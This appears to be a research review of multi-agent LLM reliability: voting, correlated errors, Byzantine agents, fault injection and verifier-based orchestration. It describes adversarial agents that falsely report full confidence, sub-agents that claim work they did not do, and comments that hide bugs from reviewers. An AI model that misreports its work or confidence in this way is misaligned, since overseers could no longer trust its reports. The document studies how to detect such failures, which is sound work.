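These calculations assume that wrong agents all give the same wrong answer. That is always true of a yes-or-no question, but agents asked for a number may give different wrong ones. If independent errors are spread evenly over ten wrong counts, two or more of the three agents agree on a wrong count 1.2% of the time. In another 9.2% of cases all three answers differ, so the orchestrator can detect that there is no majority. The right answer wins no more often than before, but most of the failures that would have gone unnoticed now show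 up as disagreements.

| How the agents err, each 20% of the time | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with the same wrong answer | 10.4% wrong | 5.8% wrong |
| Half of the errors have a common cause | 13.1% wrong | 11.0% wrong |
| Only on a hard quarter of the questions | 22.4% wrong | 23.6% wrong |
| Independently, spread over ten wrong answers | 1.2% wrong, 9.2% no majority | 0.1% wrong, 5.7% no majority |

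### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voter takes the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that its cost mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

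In the best-known test, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could use any reference books.

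Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers used a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already undergone several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure.

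The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. The difference between the observed and expected counts was about 100 standard deviations, far more than chance could explain.

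Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. Some programmers measured an angle but forgot that both 0° and 180° indicate a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. But the same mistake doesn't always cause failures on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail.

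Voting still helped in the experiment, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim otherwise. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, their later paper, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three, so voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the factor would have been more than 600.

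### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis and three of his former students. Avižienis was a leading advocate of N-version programming and later the first author of the dependability taxonomy. In the passages that Knight and Leveson quote, the critics argue that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cite a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

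Knight and Leveson reply that the UCLA researchers counted faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Counting faults can overstate or understate how often programs fail together. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code sometimes caused failures on the same input. They add that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ.

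The critics are quoted here only in passages their opponents chose, so this account is one-sided. However, a group led by David Eckhardt at NASA ran a second test, on 20 programs from four universities, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, this group, which included one of their critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

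One of the objections matters more for AI agents than it did for aircraft. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, complained that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever most of the programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. They replied that a system has also failed if it produces no output when it should. That reply is reasonable for flight software, which has to keep working. But an orchestrator that finds no majority can usually ask again or consult a person, so a visible disagreement is less harmful than a wrong answer.

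Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. Language model agents fail far more often, so their shared errors are easier to measure.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it much cheaper to produce several versions of a program, and Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with this. However, different models can make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one of the leaderboards, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models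 choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their developers differed. Getting a second answer from another developer's model may therefore help less than it appears to, especially if both models are accurate.

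The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often they are wrong on the same question. If three agents err independently 20% of the time, and any two wrong ones agree 60% of the time, a wrong answer wins the majority vote on a little over 6% of questions. That compares with 1.2% when errors are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. The rate rises if the agents tend to fail on the same questions. Sub-agents that run the same model on the same instruction probably share even more errors, though a leaderboard of different models doesn't measure that.

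In Jo and Park's worked example, five of the eight honest evaluators scored a particular wrong answer higher than a particular correct one. Those five ran models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. A single question can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that evaluators running different companies' models can make the same mistake.

### Six "malicious" agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that language model agents can tolerate six malicious agents out of seven. This seems far beyond the classical bound, under which fewer than a third of the participants may be faulty. Their main task was ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, picked because they separated strong models from weak ones. They also used ten questions from XSTest, most of which sound dangerous but are harmless, such as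 how to kill someone in a video game.

The seven agents exchanged answers over one of six networks: a chain, a tree, a star, a layered network, a random network, or a complete graph in which every agent communicates with every other. With six malicious agents, the group's final answer was right on 70% to 90% of the maths questions, depending on the network. On XSTest the range was 10% to 90%.

The six "malicious" agents, however, ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini. In the prompts that Zheng and colleagues publish, every agent is instructed to be a helpful assistant and none is instructed to lie. Before the agents exchanged messages, 63% to 71% of their maths answers were already correct, so even if the honest agent was always right, the malicious ones must have been right 57% to 67% of the time. On average, more than four of the seven agents started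 with the correct answer, so a simple vote would often have succeeded.

Zheng and colleagues then tested a method called CP-WBFT, in which agents adopt answers with higher confidence than their own. In one version, each agent reports how confident it is. In another, a small classifier uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while answering) to estimate whether the answer is right. The researchers trained this classifier on answers they had already marked as right or wrong.

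In the classifier version, the group chose the correct answer to all ten questions on every network, even though only one of the seven agents was right at the start. In this trial, the honest agent ran Llama 3.1 and the other six ran Llama 3. The method recognised a correct minority answer, which a simple vote could not have done. But it depended on a detector that had access to the models' internals, and no agent was trying to deceive that detector.

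### Does this contradict the one-third bound?

The result from Zheng and colleagues doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound concerns what a method can guarantee. A guarantee has to hold against the worst possible behaviour, including agents that coordinate and tell different lies to different recipients. Their experiment measured how often a group succeeded when some of its members were bad at arithmetic. A method can work well when some agents are weak and still fail against a determined attacker.

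An even more important difference between the tasks is that a lieutenant in the theorem can learn the commander's order only from the messages he receives, while an agent given a GSM8K problem can ignore the messages and solve the problem itself. If it is good enough at maths, it will reach the right answer however many of its neighbours are dishonest. The theorem does not assume that the participants have this ability.

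A user who receives one correct answer and six wrong ones needs a trusted agent or some independent way to recognise the correct answer. In a hierarchy, the orchestrator can pick out the correct answer, but if it redoes the whole task to do so, delegating the task has saved no work.

In the 40-file job, the orchestrator can recount the uses, but without the trace it can't check whether the sub-agent read every file. It is then in the lieutenant's position and has to rely on what the sub-agent reports.

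### Agents that lie about their confidence

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against an agent that misreports its confidence. This adversary repeated stored answers from a weak model and always reported a confidence of 1.0, the maximum. In most trials the group had seven agents: four strong, two weak but honest, and one adversary.

Lee and colleagues compared CP-WBFT with their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore what others report about their confidence. It works like this:

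1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers and scores those too.
3. It discards up to three of the answers that it scored below its own, starting with the lowest.
4. It reconsiders its answer in the light of the ones that remain.

The agents repeated the last three steps for six rounds. The table shows the strong agents' accuracy before and after the exchange when every agent could communicate with all the others.

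| Task | Strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (competition maths) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

The trials in the first four rows had one adversary, and those in the last row had three adversaries and no weak agents. Lee and colleagues also ran the trials on sparser networks, with broadly similar results. A single lying agent was enough to make CP-WBFT fail in several cases, because under its rule agents adopt whichever answer carries the most confidence. This attack is less of a concern for the version with a classifier, provided that trusted software runs the classifier and delivers its scores.

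Self-Anchored Consensus held up much better, but it mostly preserved the strong agents' accuracy without raising it. In the HMMT-25 trial, all four honest agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages. Four matching answers are a majority of seven, so an immediate vote would have been right every time. After six rounds of discussion, the majority was right on 93% of the problems. With seven agents, the procedure also takes 91 model calls per question, compared with seven for a simple vote.

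The HMMT-25 trial also had more adversaries than the classical bound allows, with three among the seven agents. Here too, the honest agents could judge the answers themselves. Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns those scores itself, and they acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong. They tested only one kind of adversary, and the agents had no tools.

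Jo and Park extended their worked example by adding more dishonest evaluators to the eight honest ones. The dishonest evaluators gave the malicious answer full marks and the honest answers zero. The system still chose a correct answer with six dishonest evaluators, but chose the malicious one with seven. The honest evaluators still had a majority of one, but their scores varied too much for such a small majority to decide the result.

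Jo and Park also compared their system with voting on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. Their system got 71 right, against 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a simple majority. They calculated the voting scores without running the votes, by assuming that each voting method would accept an answer of a certain rank, such as one near the middle. The comparison depends heavily on that assumption.

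### Agreement when there is no right answer

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, used a task with no correct answer to work out. Each honest agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on any one of these starting numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a number with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

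Even when all the agents were honest, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Groups running Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Success fell from 46.6% for groups of four agents to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Warning the Qwen3-14B groups in the prompt that malicious agents might be present reduced their success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though all the agents were honest.

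The researchers then added between one and four malicious agents to eight honest ones and ran each setting 25 times. Success fell further, but the groups usually failed by running out of time and rarely agreed on an invalid number. An orchestrator can detect the first kind of failure with a time limit, which would not reveal a false agreement.

The honest agents all see the same numbers, so ordinary software could have ended this game in one round by telling each of them to choose the lowest. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the danger of letting models improvise a protocol than of how well they can reach agreement. It covers only two fairly small models from one family and one malicious strategy. A typical hierarchy also avoids the problem because the orchestrator decides.

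### Grouping answers by meaning

Before counting votes, a program has to decide which answers are the same. Most of the experiments kept this simple. Zheng and colleagues had agents end with "Answer:" and a number, which a program extracted. Multiple-choice questions need only a letter.

Comparing answers can be difficult even when they are numbers. Knight and Leveson knew from an earlier experiment that two correct programs could produce slightly different numbers because they did the arithmetic in a different order, so they gave every programmer the same comparison function, which ignored small differences. This prevented false disagreements, but the reduced precision contributed to the failures of the four programs that compared cosines. Two noticeably different angles can have almost equal cosines, which the function treated as the same.

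One way to group answers written as sentences is to test whether each implies the other. "There are three uses, all in `reports.py`" and "`reports.py` contains all three uses" pass this test, so they go in the same group. "There is a use in `reports.py`" follows from both but implies neither, so it goes in a separate group. A language model, or a smaller model trained for the purpose, can be used to run the test. Each new answer joins the first group whose sample answer matches it, or starts a new group if none does.

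Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They ask one model the same question several times and measure how widely its answers spread across the groups. A wide spread suggests that the model is making something up. The method can't detect a common-cause error within a single model, where the model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answers then all fall into one group.

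Long reports are harder to compare. A report with 30 claims, each independently 98% likely to be correct, has only a 55% chance of containing no mistakes. Two such reports will rarely agree in every detail, so the orchestrator would have to split them into claims and group the similar ones. Even then, the reports would cover different things. If one of three security reviewers describes a flaw and the other two don't mention it, they may have examined that code and found it safe, or never looked at it. If the orchestrator counts their silence as two votes against the flaw, it could discard the most useful finding.

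The experiments with short answers offer little guidance here because their success rates come from questions that an agent could answer from the prompt alone, with no files to search and no work to describe. They do show that agents can make the same mistakes and that a confident liar can mislead a group, and both problems could affect long reports.

Voting doesn't suit claims that agents make about their own work. If three sub-agents each write, "I reviewed all 40 files," any grouping method will count the identical sentences as a unanimous vote, even though each sentence describes a different agent's review. If the first agent opened only 12 files, the other two agents' statements don't support its claim.

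## Experiments that put errors into a sub-agent's result

In fault injection, an experimenter plants a known error in a working system and checks whether the system detects it. Because the experimenter knows which reports are false, they can measure how often an orchestrator catches them. In the `parse_date` job, a researcher could let the sub-agent find all seven uses, change "seven" to "three" in its reply, and see whether the orchestrator deletes the function anyway.

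### Where the error goes

The simplest method is to edit the result's text. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model makes the smallest fluent change that introduces an error, such as a different date or quantity. A separate judge compares the final answer with a reference answer that the working agents never see. One control condition changes only how an agent presents its work, which helps separate the effect of false content from the effect of rewording.

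*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes an experiment that introduces the error earlier, in a tool call. After the model writes the call but before it runs, software replaces one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent can't refuse the change and can catch it only by noticing that the result looks odd. In the 40-file job, the equivalent would be to change the sub-agent's search from `parse_date` to `parse_datetime`, and the sub-agent would then report honestly on the wrong function.

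The error can also be part of the task. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for agents, adds network errors and delays at random, but it builds semantic faults permanently into particular tasks. In one task, a knowledge base contains an article telling staff to install a program called FortiClient and another stating that a different program is replacing it. No call returns an error, and a retry returns the same two articles, so the agent has to notice the contradiction itself.

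### The self-healing orchestrator

Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a control program that tries to recover from planted faults. They call it an orchestrator, but it manages tool calls and has no sub-agents, so a tool's output takes the place of a sub-agent's report. It works like this:

1. The program runs the next step and records the output, the delay and any error message.
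2. It looks for signs of failure, such as a timeout, a missing field or two sources that disagree.
3. It infers the likely cause.
4. It chooses a remedy for that cause, within a fixed budget of attempts, time and cost. It might retry after a timeout, but fetch newer documents if the evidence is out of date.
5. A verifier checks the result. A rejection counts as a new sign of failure and sends the program back to step 3.
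6. If the budget runs out, the program returns a partial answer with a warning, asks for help or stops.

The main benchmark had 100 invented tasks and used simulated tools, including an order lookup, a calculator and a document search. A deterministic program replaced the language model. The researchers injected seven kinds of runtime fault: timeouts, unavailable tools, malformed outputs, changed schemas, partial responses, stale information and contradictory evidence. The probability of a fault at each eligible step ranged from 0% to 50%.

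The researchers compared the self-healing program with four simpler ones. A static workflow ran a fixed sequence of tools, and a retry-only program repeated failed calls. A ReAct-style program imitated an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting. A full-replanning program discarded the failed attempt and started again. In a separate experiment, they sometimes replaced a correct tool output with a plausible wrong one that raised no error.

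| Method | Success with runtime faults | Silent failures with semantic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Static workflow | 70.1% | 15.2% |
| Retry-only | 94.5% | 14.6% |
| ReAct-style | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| Full replanning | 93.8% | 15.5% |
| Self-healing, no verifier | Not in this comparison | 17.6% |
| Self-healing, with verifier | 98.8% | 0.0% |

Diagnosing the cause helped with runtime faults, especially when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one recovery attempt, the self-healing program succeeded in 94.0% of runs, compared with 88.2% for full replanning and 85.3% for retrying. In another test, removing the diagnosis step reduced success from 99.3% to 95.7%. Removing the verifier made no difference, because the runtime faults usually produced an explicit error signal.

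In the tests with semantic errors, the programs that monitored only runtime status failed silently in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs. These rates mostly reflect how many errors Babu and Agrawal planted, not how often agents fail silently in general. They set the probability of a semantic error to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, which averages 15%. For every program without a verifier, the success rate and the silent failure rate add up to 100%, so these programs seem to have caught none of the errors. Planting twice as many errors would probably have roughly doubled the silent failure rates.

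The differences between these programs probably also mean little. The random seed for each fault depended partly on the method under test, so some methods may have received more errors than others. The self-healing program without its verifier had the highest rate, which makes sense if its diagnosis step had no signal to use.

### How the verifier knew the right answer

Each task in the benchmark came with an expected answer and a success criterion. A semantic error meant an output that violated this criterion, and Babu and Agrawal state that the verifier used the same "controlled task success criteria". The verifier was therefore testing for exactly the property that made an output count as wrong. Similarly, an orchestrator that had been told beforehand that the 40 files contain seven uses could reject any report with another number.

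The 0.0% result still shows that the program's recovery loop could turn a rejection into a correct answer, using about 1.14 verifier calls per run. But it does not measure how well a verifier would recognise a wrong answer without the criterion, which is the difficult part of checking delegated work.

Babu and Agrawal limit their claim to the fault templates they wrote. They point out that real requests may be ambiguous, correct answers may be unknown, and verifiers make mistakes. They wrote both the tasks and the recovery rules, so the rules may work better on these tasks than on real work. None of the simpler programs had a verifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether retrying with the same verifier would have done as well.

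They also ran a small test in which a live language model chose the tools and wrote the answers. The system detected a failure in 14 of 30 runs with the verifier, compared with 6 of 30 without it. All 30 runs succeeded with the verifier and 29 succeeded without it, a difference too small to support a conclusion about final answers.

### Faulty agents in different team structures

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested agents running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and planted errors in two ways. The first method rewrote an agent's instructions so that it did its usual job but introduced mistakes that other agents would find hard to spot. The second intercepted an agent's messages and altered a chosen share of the lines, 20% by default.

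The researchers made one agent faulty at a time in six existing multi-agent systems, two linear, two flat and two hierarchical. The tasks were writing code, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating sentences and judging which of two texts was better. Performance fell by an average of 23.7% in the linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, 10.5% in the flat systems, where agents exchange messages as equals, and 5.5% in the hierarchical ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of planting errors, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact sizes of the drops.

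This advantage may not extend to most orchestrators, because the hierarchical systems differed from ordinary delegation. In one of them, two agents debated the same question and a third judged the debate. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. An orchestrator that gives each sub-agent a different set of files has only one version of each result. One linear system and one flat system were also tested only on the code task, where errors did the most damage, which may have widened the gap.

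The experiments on code reveal more about what agents notice. Semantic errors, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, did more damage than syntactic errors, which break the rules of the programming language. Syntactic errors had little effect on one linear system, which ran its code through a compiler. More errors sometimes led to better results. Three systems did better when the share of altered lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, apparently because the message looked wrong enough for another agent to ask for corrections.

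A false statement about the work could also hide an error. In one example, an agent noticed a bug in a short function but accepted the same code when a comment said the bug had been corrected. Huang and colleagues report that such comments could mislead all six systems. Like the claim "I reviewed all 40 files", the comment describes work that nobody did and discourages the reader from checking.

Errors in the instructions did more damage than errors in carrying them out. In Camel, a two-agent system, the success rate on code was 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent following them was. The difference was similar in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with a product manager and an engineer. An orchestrator that checks every sub-agent's report would still miss errors in its own instructions.

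Huang and colleagues then told the agents to challenge each other's work and added an inspector, another agent that read and corrected every message. In one linear system, a faulty coder had reduced the success rate from 76.2% to 43.3%, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0%. Unlike Babu and Agrawal's verifier, the inspector did not have the expected answers. But the tasks were short programming problems that it could solve itself, as the agents in the voting experiments could.

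### Does an orchestrator contain errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. They ran nine models on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair, without planting any errors, and compared a single agent with four team arrangements. Each team had the same total reasoning budget as the single agent. In the independent arrangement, three agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.

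The table shows the average results. The third column is calculated from the success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Reported "trace-level" amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents debating as equals | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator plus debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

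The single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks, so no team could have failed 17 times as often. Kim and colleagues define the larger figures as a measure of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the text in the traces. This definition is still puzzling, because they count no coordination failures among the independent agents, which have the highest figure. For failed tasks, they put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than the ratio calculated from the averages in the table.

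A calculation also shows that 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates for three agents working on separate parts. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that the ratio can't exceed the number of agents if their errors are independent and any surviving error spoils the result. With n agents that each fail with probability p, the ratio is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p. If three agents each err 20% of the time and the orchestrator catches no errors, the whole job fails 48.8% of the time, or 2.4 times as often as one part. If the orchestrator catches and corrects half of the errors, each part has a 10% chance of containing an uncorrected error, and the job fails 27.1% of the time.

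Kim and colleagues report that teams with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average, which they attribute to cross-checking before the results are combined. The largest reduction was 31.4%, in financial analysis, where numerical outputs are easier to check. But the overall success rate with a central orchestrator was no better than with one agent. In their statistical model of performance, error amplification had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658), and they conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences better.

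The April 2026 revision of the paper also tests three newer models, but only on web research tasks. With a central orchestrator, GPT-5.2 solved 48% of the tasks, compared with 45% alone, and two Gemini 3.0 models improved by more. Independent agents did worse than a single agent when they used GPT-5.2, but slightly better when they used either Gemini model. These tests partially replicate the success rates, but they don't repeat the measurement of amplification or show whether Huang and colleagues' ranking of team structures would hold for newer models.

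### Detecting an error or diluting it

An orchestrator can reach the right answer without noticing that a report is wrong. In a majority vote, for example, two correct reports outvote an incorrect third. To detect the error, the orchestrator would have to identify the third report as false, for instance by opening a file that the sub-agent had missed. The difference matters because ordinary delegation usually produces only one report on each part of the task, which leaves no correct reports to outvote a wrong one.

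Huang and colleagues' hierarchical results seem to come mainly from dilution, since the agent at the top chose between competing answers. Some errors were detected elsewhere. In one Camel run, for example, an agent pointed out a planted bug, and the correction happened to fix an older bug too. Kim and colleagues can't separate dilution from detection because they had no planted error to follow from a sub-agent's report to the final answer. An orchestrator may also choose badly when reports conflict. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that orchestrators can weigh a report by its author's stated identity instead of its evidence.

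Scoring only the final answer hides this difference, and it can also hide a success. The judge in *From Local Errors to System Failures* counts a refusal to answer as incorrect, so an orchestrator that noticed a false report and stopped would get the same mark as one that accepted it. For someone about to delete a function, stopping would be much better. An experiment on detection therefore also needs to record whether the orchestrator questioned the report.

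### What planted errors leave out

Because the experimenter decides how many errors to plant, these experiments can't measure how often errors occur naturally. Developers need that rate to decide whether a check is good enough, and they have to get it by observing agents at work. For example, a check that misses one in ten wrong reports lets through 1 wrong report out of every 1,000 reports if 1% are wrong, but 30 if 30% are wrong.

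Experiments may also plant errors in the wrong place. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors that arose naturally in three systems that write research reports. The orchestrator was responsible for 84.7% of the errors in the final reports of one system, 52.6% in another and 100% in the third. Many of the errors in the first two systems concerned citations. In one case, a search agent invented a claim and the agents above it passed it on faithfully. Injecting an error into a sub-agent's result imitates this kind of failure, but an experiment limited to it would have missed at least half of the final errors in each system.

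A planted error may be unusually easy to catch, even when it is in the right place. If a researcher changes "seven" to "three" after the sub-agent has finished, the trace still lists all seven uses. A program that compares the report with the trace will find the mismatch, and the sub-agent will probably give the right number if the orchestrator asks again. But if the sub-agent searches for `parse_date(` and misses four calls, its trace also shows three, and asking again may well produce the same answer. A check that catches every planted error could therefore miss this one.

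Natural errors also tend to occur on harder tasks, where a verifier is more likely to be wrong too. Babu and Agrawal first confirmed that their system could complete every task without injected faults. This ensures that the injected fault causes any failure, but it also excludes tasks that the system would have got wrong on its own.

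## Trials of systems that check each sub-task before accepting it

Experiments with planted errors don't show how well a check works on mistakes that agents make themselves. Several research systems run on ordinary tasks and check each sub-agent's result before it reaches the orchestrator, without having the expected answer. In some, the planning model writes the check, and in others a verifier model judges whether the result looks adequate.

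### VeriMAP: the planner writes the checks

VeriMAP, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, resembles a recovery block whose acceptance tests come from a language model. It divides the orchestrator's job between a planner, which is a model, and a coordinator, which runs the plan. It works like this:

1. The planner splits the task into sub-tasks and arranges them in a dependency graph, which records whose output each sub-task needs.
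2. It gives every output a name and a format, so that later sub-agents can refer to it exactly.
3. It writes checks for each sub-task. Some are Python assertions, which a program runs. Others are plain-language instructions, which a verifier model applies with the help of tools.
4. A sub-agent carries out the sub-task. It sees its own instruction and the earlier outputs it needs, but not the user's original request.
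5. The result must pass every check. If it fails one, the sub-agent tries again with the error message or the verifier's explanation, up to three attempts in all.
6. If no attempt passes, the planner reads the record of the failure and writes a new plan. After five failed plans, the system reports failure.

In one maths problem, a check written by VeriMAP's planner caught an error that a generic verifier missed. The task was to find a real number x that is not a solution of (1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0 for any value of a. Solving for a gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so the sub-agent answered with both numbers. But at x = −2 the equation holds for every a, so only 2 is right. The generic verifier followed the sub-agent's reasoning and accepted both. The planner's check substituted each candidate into the original equation, which exposed the mistake,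 and the next attempt gave the right answer.

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with two other planning systems, one without a verifier and one with a generic verifier, a model that checked each result against the sub-task's instruction. All three planning systems used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the sub-agents.

| Benchmark | One GPT-4.1 agent | Plan, no verifier | Plan, generic verifier | VeriMAP, single pass | VeriMAP |
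|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% | 40.5% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 89.2% | 93.6% |
| Olympiads (competition maths) | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 41.2% |

VeriMAP came first on all five benchmarks, but some of its leads over the single agent were small. It led by three of 74 test tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard and by two of 500 problems on Olympiads. The 9.8-point gain on Olympiads highlighted in the paper's introduction came from a different trial, with OpenAI's o3 as the planner.

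Results were also less consistent with other planners. On the news questions, VeriMAP with Claude Sonnet 4 as planner scored 64.6%, compared with 79.0% for the generic verifier and 84.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 working alone. With o3 as planner, it also scored lower than the generic verifier. Nearly all of VeriMAP's checks on this benchmark were in plain language, at least with GPT-4.1 as planner, whereas most of those on the programming and maths benchmarks were in Python.

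### How much of the gain comes from the checks?

The generic-verifier system also lacked VeriMAP's named, structured outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. The generic verifier ran on GPT-4o-mini and used criteria no more detailed than the instruction, while GPT-4.1 wrote VeriMAP's criteria. Some of the difference may come from the output format, and some from a stronger model writing criteria for each sub-task in advance.

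According to the paper's appendix, the single-pass versions ran the plan once and passed on even the results that failed a check, without retrying. If so, the checks could not have corrected anything, yet single-pass VeriMAP beat the system without a verifier by 32 points on GSM8K, and the generic verifier's single-pass version beat that same system by 25. Either the sub-agents did retry within the pass, or something other than acting on the checks produced much of the gain. Allowing VeriMAP to replan added another 2.7 to 9.5 points, which is better evidence that acting on a failed check helps.

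Xu and colleagues also counted the checks' mistakes. On BigCodeBench-Hard, the generic verifier passed faulty work on 71.6% of tasks, the same share that its system got wrong, so it seems to have caught no errors. VeriMAP's checks passed faulty work on only 23.0% of tasks, but they also rejected correct work on 21.6%. On Olympiads, they passed wrong answers on 55.4% of problems, and VeriMAP's final error rate was 58.8%. Nearly all of its remaining wrong answers therefore seem to have passed their checks, partly because rejected answers got another attempt. Xu and colleagues don't state exactly what the percentages are shares of.

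The extra cost was about a tenth of a cent per task at the API prices that Xu and colleagues assumed. The sub-agents' work cost the most, followed by verification and then planning. The planner wrote many Python checks for the programming tasks, which kept verification cheap there. On BigCodeBench-Hard, VeriMAP averaged about 14 Python checks and 1.85 plans per task. The generic-verifier system averaged 1.07 plans, as it rarely detected a reason to replan.

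### Two checks for the 40-file job

Suppose VeriMAP's planner gives a sub-agent the search for `parse_date`. It asks for a list called `uses`, with a file and line number for each use, and a list called `files_checked`. It might then write this Python check:

```python
import linecache

assert set(result["files_checked"]) == set(assigned_files)
for use in result["uses"]:
    text = linecache.getline(use["file"], use["line"])
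    assert "parse_date" in text
```

The check detects an invented location, unless the line happens to contain the name, and it detects a file missing from the sub-agent's list. But the sub-agent wrote that list and could have opened only 12 files, then copied all 40 names from its instruction. The last line of the check also accepts calls to `parse_datetime`, because that name begins with `parse_date`. The check accepts the false count of three too, as would any test that reads only the reported lines.

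The check also rejects the right answer, because four of the seven uses call the function under a shorter name and their lines don't contain `parse_date`. A sub-agent that reports all seven gets an error message about those four lines. It may well drop them on the next attempt, and the check then accepts the incomplete result.

A plain-language check can be broader:

> Accept the result only if it lists every use of `parse_date` in the 40 files, including calls under an imported alias, with a file and line number for each.

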